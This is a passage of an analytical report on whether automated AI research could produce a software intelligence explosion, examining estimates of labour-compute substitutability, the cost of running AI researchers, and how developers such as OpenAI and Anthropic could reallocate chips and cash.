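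The same reader pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in 13 years, and research labour perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. If neither could replace the other, labour should have become the bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute, but that share is not shrinking. Davidson accepted this as evidence against a low ρ if *K* means raw compute. He thought it was weaker evidence if *K* means the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because that number has changed much less.

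### What companies' spending suggests

The only attempt to estimate σ for AI research directly depends on the same choice. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's laboratory DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at what companies did as pay rose relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by buying much more compute per employee. If each company chooses the cheapest mix, then:

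ln(*K*/*L*) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + a constant

A 10% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 28% more compute per employee if σ is 2.58, and the same amount as before if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business-data company whose figures did not separate researchers from other staff. DeepMind's accounts covered pay from 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's covered 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with figures from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company had probably used.

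They had almost no direct data on research compute, so they took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's notable models and divided by three. That ratio came from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

In the baseline version, where research depends on total compute, the estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and the formula would have no ceiling. In the second version, research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, so the experiments must get larger as its models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model rules out a negative σ, so the natural reading is zero, or perfect complements. More researchers would then achieve nothing without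 more near-frontier experiments.

One modelling choice can reverse the answer. For example, suppose the price of computation halves, the largest training run grows tenfold, and a company doubles its spending on experiments while its staff and their pay stay the same.

| | Measured as total compute | Measured as near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Halves | Rises fivefold |
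| Amount the company buys | Four times as much | 60% less |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.57 |

In both columns, the company has identical accounts and spends a larger share of its money on compute. In the first, compute has become cheaper, and the company buys so much more of it that the share rises, as one would expect of substitutes. In the second, compute has become more expensive, and the share rises as if the company could not do without it.

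The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu report only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the years they list for each company add up to 25. The ratio they use to estimate research compute is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute. An error in this ratio would affect σ only if its size changed over time.

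The fixed ratio especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The calculation then mainly tests whether a company with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when pay rose relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

When they tried other samples and methods, σ stayed close to zero or negative in the second version, but the baseline estimate changed substantially. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling on the pace of research, although a high one of about 300 times today's pace.

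Later work has not resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that estimates still range from perfect complements to substitutes. Its simulations produce a software explosion in 49% of cases, but they leave out limits on experiment compute.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Erdil and Barnett took their −0.4 from American manufacturing. Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Most cover periods too short for firms to reorganise. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would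 be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they do not establish a better estimate. Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases these judgements on conversations with researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments and improving every part of the software. Someone who expects less from those measures could accept a lower ceiling.

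His strongest reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments the same chips can run, the formula's output doubles whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling on research speed then rises as the software improves.

Experiments that need less and less compute don't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because compute needs were falling in the past too. Allowing for this in both the past and the future raises Ho and Whitfill's *r* for OpenAI on fixed hardware from about 0.3 to about 0.6, so progress would still fade, but more slowly.

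The reply is weaker still if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a frontier training run and for a test one-hundredth its size by the same proportion. If a developer uses the savings to train more ambitious models, its tests must grow too, so it can run no more of them than before. It could run more by keeping its models at the same level of ability for a while, but it would then be reducing the compute its AI needs rather than making it more capable.

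Davidson also argues that researchers may be able to predict the results of large runs from very small ones. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a developer can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one large run. But human researchers already do some of this, and in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage from small tests changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. To change either, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. Some improvements may be hard to evaluate this way. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger runs, according to Epoch AI, so a small test understates its value.

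The historical record gives Davidson better support. If σ were zero and only near-frontier experiments counted, the growing scarcity of those experiments would have kept research effort flat or falling for a decade. Steady progress over that time would then mean that ideas had not become harder to find at all, which would be very unusual for any field of research. But the evidence for steady progress is weak, and a σ of 0.7 or 0.8 would fit the record much more easily than zero.

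Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, already accounting for the limit on experiment compute. That estimate is for effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. At the recent rate, hardware and software progress together would take about four and a half years to produce the same rise.

The formula shows how demanding this definition is. Suppose *r* is 1.4, algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year before automation, and the compute needed per experiment does not fall. Even with unlimited labour from the first day, software would improve only about 100-fold in a year at a ρ of −0.2 and about 470-fold at −0.15. A 100,000-fold improvement would require a ρ above about −0.08, near the top of Davidson's likely range, unless returns to research were higher or experiments needed much less compute. A hundredfold improvement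 in a year would still be dramatic, and a developer could achieve it without raising money for new chips.

### Tests that would narrow the range

Researchers could learn much more by deliberately varying labour and compute, for example by randomising teams' compute budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose. They also suggest testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in larger ones. That would show whether near-frontier experiments are necessary, and Whitfill and Wu's result reverses if one assumes they are.

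Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies should randomly vary the labour and experiment compute that teams receive. This would be expensive with human staff, so they propose using AI labour instead. That would also allow much larger differences between teams, since a company could give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another, which it could hardly do with people.

Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answers would help to establish α, but would help much less with ρ. With α at 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 38% at a ρ of −0.4, by 40% at −0.2 and by 41% at 0, and no manager could tell these apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress would be about four, six and ten times as fast, respectively.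 To estimate ρ, the survey would therefore have to ask about increases of that size, which no manager has experienced.

Nobody appears to have published results from any of these tests. Cunningham and colleagues still listed them as missing evidence in September 2026, and Whitfill and Wu had said a year earlier that they planned randomised trials.

The closest substitute so far comes from *TasteVal* (2026), which tested whether Anthropic's Opus 5.0 did better research when it thought more. In one of four settings, the model could not sit idle between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. Across the four settings, the model's results, expressed as a "compute multiplier", improved as it thought more. Extra thinking can therefore make up for some compute. But the formula predicts such an improvement at every ρ in the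 table, including −1. Estimating ρ would require increasing thinking much further, at several experiment budgets, to find where the gains level off.

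## What it costs to run AI researchers

Running an AI researcher uses chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips assigned to Astra for one kind of training fell by 59%. Researchers put other models on most of those chips, so the total in use hardly changed, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This means that even a developer that has already paid for its chips gives up their other uses when it runs an AI researcher on them, including the revenue from any customers who are waiting.

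### How many AI researchers one developer could run

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of "at least millions" of top researchers on a short calculation. OpenAI's inference chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

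10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5) tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10^7 researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which reached a median of 7 million digital workers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 and used 44% of it to run models. To convert tokens into working days, it combined two estimates. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second is based on programming tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day. The two estimates differ by up to a factor of 33, which helps explain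 why Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 400,000 to around 300 million workers.

The result depends most on the assumption that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. The 500,000-token figure comes from models' attempts at research tasks, and matching a top expert might take far more tokens. Doubling the running cost would halve the number of researchers.

| Running cost of an expert-level AI researcher | AI researchers on OpenAI's inference chips | Range | Price of one working day |
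|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today's systems | 20 million | 2–200 million | $5 |
| 10 times higher | 2 million | 200,000–20 million | $50 |
| 100 times higher | 200,000 | 20,000–2 million | $500 |

The prices assume $10 per million tokens, the rate Epoch AI uses for GPT-5. In the last row, an AI researcher costs about as much as a software engineer who earns $50–100 an hour. That is much less than developers pay the best human researchers, but it might be too expensive to meet the cost condition for full automation in every job.

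All these numbers are calculated as if OpenAI stopped serving customers. If it instead gave a tenth of its inference chips to research, it could run 2 million AI researchers at the amount of compute each uses today. Each would have to use a thousand times as much compute before that number fell to 2,000, which is closer to the size of a frontier developer's human research staff. At the low end of the range, a hundredfold increase would be enough.

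### What OpenAI's researchers use now

AI agents became a large part of research work at OpenAI within a year. Through August 2025, Codex, the company's coding agent, accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's token use, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For every day of human work, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

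These figures give a rough price for eight hours of agent time. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 and another four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940. Dividing by 3.1 gives about $300, which is 60 times the $5 in the first row of the table.

The comparison is rough, because customer prices include a profit margin and the $5 leaves out the cost of agents repeatedly rereading long files. An agent may also do more than a day's human work in eight hours. But these agents could not yet replace a researcher. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI researcher that needed no help might therefore cost much more than Chan and colleagues assume, so the rows for higher running costs deserve at least as much attention as the first row.

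On OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's daily inference use rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a software blogger, guesses that the jump began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a more capable model led researchers to use far more inference.

These figures show how quickly agents spread at OpenAI, but not how much of its compute they use. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one of the biggest unknowns is how AI companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and inference.

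A rough calculation suggests that agents still took only a small share of OpenAI's total compute. If 2,000 researchers each used $940 of inference a day, the total would be about $690 million a year, or 5% of the $13 billion a year that OpenAI was spending on compute in mid-2025. The average could be well above $940, because nobody outside the company knows how much the heaviest users consume. But customer prices overstate OpenAI's own costs, and its compute has grown since 2025. Internal inference could probably grow several-fold before it became OpenAI's main use of chips.

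### Cheaper work and dearer results

Two trends in running costs pull in opposite directions. Models of a given ability get cheaper to run every year, while the best available results take more and more computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both. They took the lowest prices on offer for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model used on a test. They then fitted this equation:

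log(price of running the test) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × time

The score enters as log-odds, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The last coefficient, *b*₂, measures how fast the price changes at a given score. Gundlach and colleagues' main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Test | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval | How much faster the best scores rose than scores at a constant price |
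|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 48% |
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 12% |

A developer with a fixed stock of chips would benefit from only part of this fall in prices. Prices also fell because new chips delivered more computation per dollar and sellers competed harder, neither of which lets an existing chip do more work. To isolate the effect of software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anybody can download and run, for which sellers can charge little more than their costs. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given score still fell about threefold a year.

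At that rate, a developer could run three times as many AI researchers of the same ability on the same chips each year. If expert-level AI arrived with running costs ten times today's, better software would bring them down to today's level in about two years. If the costs were a hundred times today's, it would take about four years. If automation made software progress eight times faster, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, these reductions would take about three months and six months.

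AI systems have already started to reduce their own running costs. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments to improve a smaller model that drafts text for it to check, which made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient.

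If the two gains multiply, the same chips can do about 1.4 times as much work, equivalent to roughly four months of progress at the threefold rate. OpenAI claims these gains for a product it sells, but improvements of this kind would let an AI workforce grow without new hardware.

By contrast, the price of running the top-scoring model on these three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen while inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the total cost rises tenfold. In an extreme case from December 2024, running OpenAI's o3 at a high-effort setting cost about $3,000 per task on the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

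The number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how capable they need to be. If expert-level ability is enough, the developer can keep its researchers at that level and run more of them each year. But a fixed stock of chips may support fewer researchers over time if each advance requires the best performance available.

The last column of the table gives some support to the first possibility. Higher spending explains much of the recent progress on science questions but little of the progress in mathematics and software engineering. AI research involves a lot of programming with results that a computer can check, so it may be more like those two fields. But the software engineering result rests on only 13 price observations and is consistent with no fall in price. Also, none of the tests involves weeks of research.

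Some of the fall in running costs may also depend on earlier spending. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as software progress, and a developer can distil only a model that somebody has already paid to train.

### More AI labour and fewer human tasks

Even very cheap AI researchers would achieve little if people still had to do half the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, "efficiency" is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can perform, and "capability" is the share of all tasks that AI can perform.

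The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on one holds back the rest. With unlimited AI labour, the human tasks set a ceiling:

maximum research = *L* ÷ *h*^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *h* is the share of tasks that only they can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The paper uses a σ of 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6. If humans must do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If they must do a tenth, the ceiling is over 360 times the output of the human staff alone, but the developer needs enough chips to approach it.

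Applying the model's equations to a company with 1,000 human researchers shows how the two limits interact. Each entry is the number of human researchers who, without AI, would produce as much research as the company does.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips that can run 20,000 AI researchers | Chips that can run 200,000 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,800 | 5,600 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 104,000 |
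| 99% | 21,000 | 200,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a tenfold fall in running costs raises output by less than a fifth, and buying ten times as many chips does no better. Once AI can do 99% of the tasks, either change raises output almost tenfold. Running costs matter more towards the end of the transition than at the start because less of the work then depends on people.

An explosion on fixed hardware requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. In the model, each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency and the ceiling set by human tasks must each more than double. Fast improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

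The paper measures AI capability by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, as estimated by METR. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The length AI can handle has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The variation in length among METR's test tasks implies that each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. The paper attributes just under half of the trend in task length to software and the rest to growing compute. On that basis, it estimates that the ceiling doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of research effort (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

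Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07 doublings (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Better software lets the same chips do about 2.5 times as much AI work each year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. An AI workforce on fixed hardware would therefore grow just fast enough to replace the growth in human staff that sustained recent progress. In the simulations, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

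The efficiency figure combines four estimates, and using any one of them alone can change the answer. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a threefold fall in inference prices gives 1.4 doublings. Another estimate, which counts only improvements in training methods that work equally well at every scale, gives about 0.1. According to the paper, the first is more relevant because it measures the cost of running models, but the price data and the staffing data cover different periods.

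The model leaves out experiment compute and training compute, either of which could stop an explosion. It also never reaches full automation, because it assumes people always keep some share of the tasks. It treats an AI that judges research ideas better than any person only as an efficient worker on that task, although such judgement might change which experiments a developer needs to run. The calculation is therefore most useful for understanding the transition and less useful for understanding what follows it.

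### When running costs would bring the need for money back

A developer that stopped buying chips could keep adding AI researchers as long as software made them cheaper to run. To keep up the recent pace of progress, its AI workforce would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year, because that is how fast human research staff has grown. If efficiency improves more slowly, new chips have to make up the difference:

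required growth in chips = 2.4 ÷ yearly growth in efficiency

If efficiency triples each year, the developer needs no new chips to run its AI researchers, and progress can speed up. If efficiency doubles each year, it needs about 20% more chips annually. If efficiency grows by only 10% a year, it has to more than double its chips every year, and capital would matter during an explosion much as it does now. These figures cover only the chips needed to run the AI researchers. Their experiments might require more chips however fast efficiency grows.

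A high starting cost would matter less than slow improvement. If the first expert-level systems cost a hundred times as much to run as today's, the central estimate is that a tenth of OpenAI's inference chips could still run 20,000 of them. A developer whose funding then stopped would start with fewer AI researchers, but their number could still grow at the same rate. At the low end of the range, though, the developer would have only 2,000, and money for more chips would be valuable immediately.

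The need for money would return most sharply if better research always took more inference. Suppose software cuts the compute needed for inference by two-thirds in a year, but the next improvement in research quality takes a hundred times as much inference. To keep the same number of researchers working at the higher quality, the developer would need about 33 times as many chips. Nobody could buy them that quickly at any price, so the developer would have to ration the extra inference. If only one decision in a hundred needed it, total inference would about double, and the year's efficiency gain would more than cover the increase.

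## How much research compute a developer gains by moving chips from customers

A developer that has too few chips for research and can't afford to buy more could stop serving customers and use those chips for research instead. In the extreme case, it would use all its chips for research as soon as AI systems could do the research. The gain depends on how much compute the developer had been using to serve customers.

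### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving customers. Moving every chip to research would have raised research compute from $5 billion to $6.8 billion, or by a factor of about 1.4. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. The documents included a $1 billion charge for research compute whose cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion.

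By 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Nathan Lambert told readers to watch for this shift toward customers. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware calculates that $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

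| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research compute after moving every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.4 times as much |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | 2 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.20 billion | At most $1.13 billion | At most 1.9 times |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | At most $3.02 billion | At most 1.5 times |

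Anthropic's multiple could be somewhat higher than the table shows, because internal use includes work by sales and operations staff. If a tenth of the $5.93 billion went to such work and Anthropic moved those chips to research too, research compute would grow about 1.7-fold.

A 1.5-fold increase equals about four months of growth in the world's stock of AI chips, at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. Once AI systems do all the research, a developer that runs 1.5 times as many of them and gives them 1.5 times as much experiment compute would make progress at most about 1.5 times as fast, but it can get this increase only once. In the earlier example where compute drives progress, 12,000 chips instead of 8,000 would shorten the next doubling of software efficiency from two years to 16 months. The doubling after that would still take 32 months.

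### Why spending is only a rough guide to chips

These multiples compare spending, and a dollar does not always buy the same amount of compute. Anthropic spent $5 billion of its $9.9 billion third-quarter compute bill on costly short-term compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on compute for research and $3 billion on compute for customers, but pays twice as much per chip for the customers' share because it rented those chips at short notice. Moving those chips to research would give it only 25% more research chips, not the 50% implied by comparing the two amounts spent.

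How much work a chip does also depends on its use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that experiments leave chips idle while researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. Chips that serve customers may do even less work. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumed that they reached about 10% of their peak speed, because developers find it hard to process many customers' requests together. The same chips might therefore do more computation in research than they did serving customers.

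The chips' location also affects how useful they are for research. OpenAI rented compute from at least three suppliers in 2024, and Dean thought the connections between their data centres were probably not good enough for a larger training run. Chips taken from customers may therefore be more useful for running AI researchers and small experiments than for training a frontier model.

### What the customers were paying for

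Anthropic received $16.3 billion in revenue from customers in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve them. If it had served nobody, it would have freed $3 billion worth of compute for research. It would also have saved about $3.1 billion in partner fees and marketing, but it would have lost all that revenue and ended up with about $13 billion less. Anthropic would have done better to keep its customers and buy the same compute at four times the usual price, if anyone had been willing to sell it.

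Moving chips from customers to research therefore eases a shortage of chips but worsens a shortage of money. It makes financial sense only if the developer cannot buy enough hardware at any reasonable price, or if it values faster research far more than the lost revenue.

Moving some chips to research loses less revenue than moving others. Cutting off free users would have given Anthropic up to 11% more research compute with no immediate loss of revenue, although some free users later become paying customers. Better software also frees chips. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 reduced the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If serving all paying customers cost 40% less and demand stayed the same, Anthropic could raise its research compute by 16% and keep every customer. But demand has exceeded its capacity, so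 it would have to turn away new business to keep those chips for research.

The cost of breaking customer contracts is harder to estimate. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue depended on how much customers used, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Those customers could move to a rival quickly and would have no obligation to return, but their freedom to leave doesn't tell us what Anthropic would owe them if it stopped serving them. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, so even a partial withdrawal of service could be costly if it drove one of them away.

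### How long the cash would last

Without revenue, Anthropic would have to pay for its hardware out of savings. On 30 June 2026, it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). That comes to $131.7 billion, or about $237 billion with the money it raised in November.

The yearly bill is much less certain than the savings. Doubling the first-half compute bill gives $17.9 billion a year, but the third-quarter bill was already running at $39.6 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. The terms in its article reproduce that figure:

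| Supplier | Stated amount | Period used | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | $3.1 billion a month | At full delivery | $37.2 billion |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | 5 years | $32.2 billion |
| Google | $114.5 billion | 7 years and 4 months | $15.6 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | 10 years | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 6 years and 7 months | $6.8 billion |
| Total | | | $102.9 billion |

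Anthropic's own totals give a similar figure. Roughly $450 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. The close match is partly luck, because that total also includes smaller contracts and the payments rise over time. Payments of $70.7 billion are due in the year to September 2027, and the rest averages about $117 billion a year after that.

| Yearly payments for compute | With $131.7 billion | With $237 billion |
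|---|---|---|
| $17.9 billion (first half of 2026, doubled) | 7.4 years | 13 years |
| $39.6 billion (third quarter, times four) | 3.3 years | 6.0 years |
| $103 billion (five large contracts, fully delivered) | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| $70.7 billion in the first year, then $117 billion | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |

The first row describes a fleet that Anthropic has already outgrown. The last two rows are better guides to the future, because Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the chips. It can leave the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts only in narrow cases, such as a serious breach by the supplier. Cancelling the more flexible SpaceXAI contract would reduce the $103 billion to about $66 billion and make the original cash last two years instead of 1.3, but Anthropic would lose chips it wanted for research.

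The table leaves out wages, data, interest on the Broadcom leases and any compensation for customers. Apart from compute, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic's operating costs came to about $5 billion in the first half of 2026, some of which it did not pay in cash. Including all of these costs would shorten the 7.4 years in the first row to 4.7, but would change the rows with larger compute bills much less. Interest on savings, which earned Anthropic more than $1 billion in the same period, would lengthen these times a little.

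Contracts that Anthropic has already signed would add more research compute than moving chips from customers. Measured by cost, the $103 billion a year of compute under contract is about 2.6 times what Anthropic used in the third quarter. But Anthropic needs revenue from customers to pay for those deliveries for more than a year or two, unless investors keep supplying money.

### Moving chips within research

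A developer can also reassign its research chips by pausing final training runs, but this would release little compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts before going public. Pausing these runs would have increased the compute available for other research and development by 11% at OpenAI, 14% at Z.ai and 29% at MiniMax.

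To get these shares, Denain and Wu estimated how much compute it took to train each released model and priced it at assumed rental rates. One video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The estimates are therefore rough, but in all three cases most research compute was used for work other than final training.

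A developer may gain more by moving chips from experiments to AI researchers. Suppose it has just automated its research and uses 5% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 95% for their experiments. Moving another 15% of the chips to AI researchers would quadruple their number and reduce experiment compute by only about a sixth. The table applies the earlier formula for the pace of research, assuming that a 1% increase in either input initially speeds up progress by 0.5%.

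| Share of research chips that runs AI researchers | Pace if ρ is −1 | Pace if ρ is −0.4 | Pace if ρ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Raising the share of research chips that run AI researchers to 20% speeds up research about as much as taking every chip from customers would, without reducing revenue. Raising it further helps only if AI labour can readily replace experiments. If ρ is −1, a developer that gives half its research chips to AI researchers loses everything it gained by moving to 20%. A developer that starts closer to the best split would gain less, and too little is known about real splits to say how close today's companies are.

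### The split in AI 2027

Dean's forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a leading company automates its research during 2027. He described his figures for how that company would use its chips as a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
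| Writing artificial training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share of compute used for experiments rises by 21 percentage points during 2027, while the share used to serve customers falls by only seven. Most of the extra experiment compute comes from training runs and synthetic data generation. Dean kept the share for running AI researchers at 6% because he expected research labour to be abundant by then and experiment compute to be scarce.

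The company keeps serving customers throughout the scenario. Its fleet grows from the equivalent of 7 million Nvidia H100 chips in early 2027 to 15 million in late 2027, so the number serving customers rises from 1.4 million to almost 2 million even though their share of the fleet falls. The number used for experiments grows more than fivefold over the same period, with new hardware contributing a factor of about 2.1 and the change in shares a factor of 2.5. Over the whole period from 2024, new hardware contributes far more than the change in shares, a factor of 60 compared with 9. The scenario therefore assumes very large new spending, including $45 billion on compute in the last quarter of 2027 alone.

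Customers have since taken more of OpenAI's chips than Dean expected. He put their share at 30% in 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 50%. His figure of 4% for experiments in 2024 also looks low, since Epoch AI attributes two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending to research other than final training. The categories differ, because Dean counts attempts that never led to a released model as training and counts artificial data separately. But if experiments already take a large share, a developer has less room to increase it than the scenario assumes.

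### Renting or buying hardware that others hold

Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading developers, as Epoch AI notes, and OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb more of it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips and SpaceXAI about 600,000. Based on the division of spending in early 2026, Anthropic would have gained roughly 400,000 more for research by cutting off all its customers. It would have gained about 600,000 by renting all the compute SpaceXAI used, and could have kept its customers.

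Anthropic has rented a large amount of SpaceXAI's capacity, and the cost shows why capital is again a constraint under this option. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted in Willison (2026). The monthly bill once all the capacity is delivered has since grown to $3.1 billion, about twice what Anthropic was paying for all its compute in the first half of the year.

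A developer may be unable to get more chips even if it has the money, because the companies with the most chips compete with it. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). If AI research were speeding up, these companies would have even more reason to keep their chips or charge more for them.

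Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta already own large fleets of chips that do other work, which they could switch to frontier AI. Dean estimated that in late 2024 each company used only about 30% of its AI chips to develop and run frontier AI, and that most of the rest ran recommendation systems. Switching all of them would have more than tripled the compute available for frontier AI. Neither company would have had to raise money for new chips, but both would have lost income from their main businesses. Google would also have had to break contracts with the cloud customers that rent some of its chips.

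### A sprint of months

For a developer like Anthropic, giving up customers would increase research compute at first but reduce the total amount it could pay for. Suppose it has $237 billion, pays $103 billion a year for compute and $10 billion for other costs, and can raise no more money. Without customers, its money would last about 2.1 years. If it kept its customers and revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, it would have about $55 billion a year left after partner fees and marketing, and its money would last about 4.1 years.

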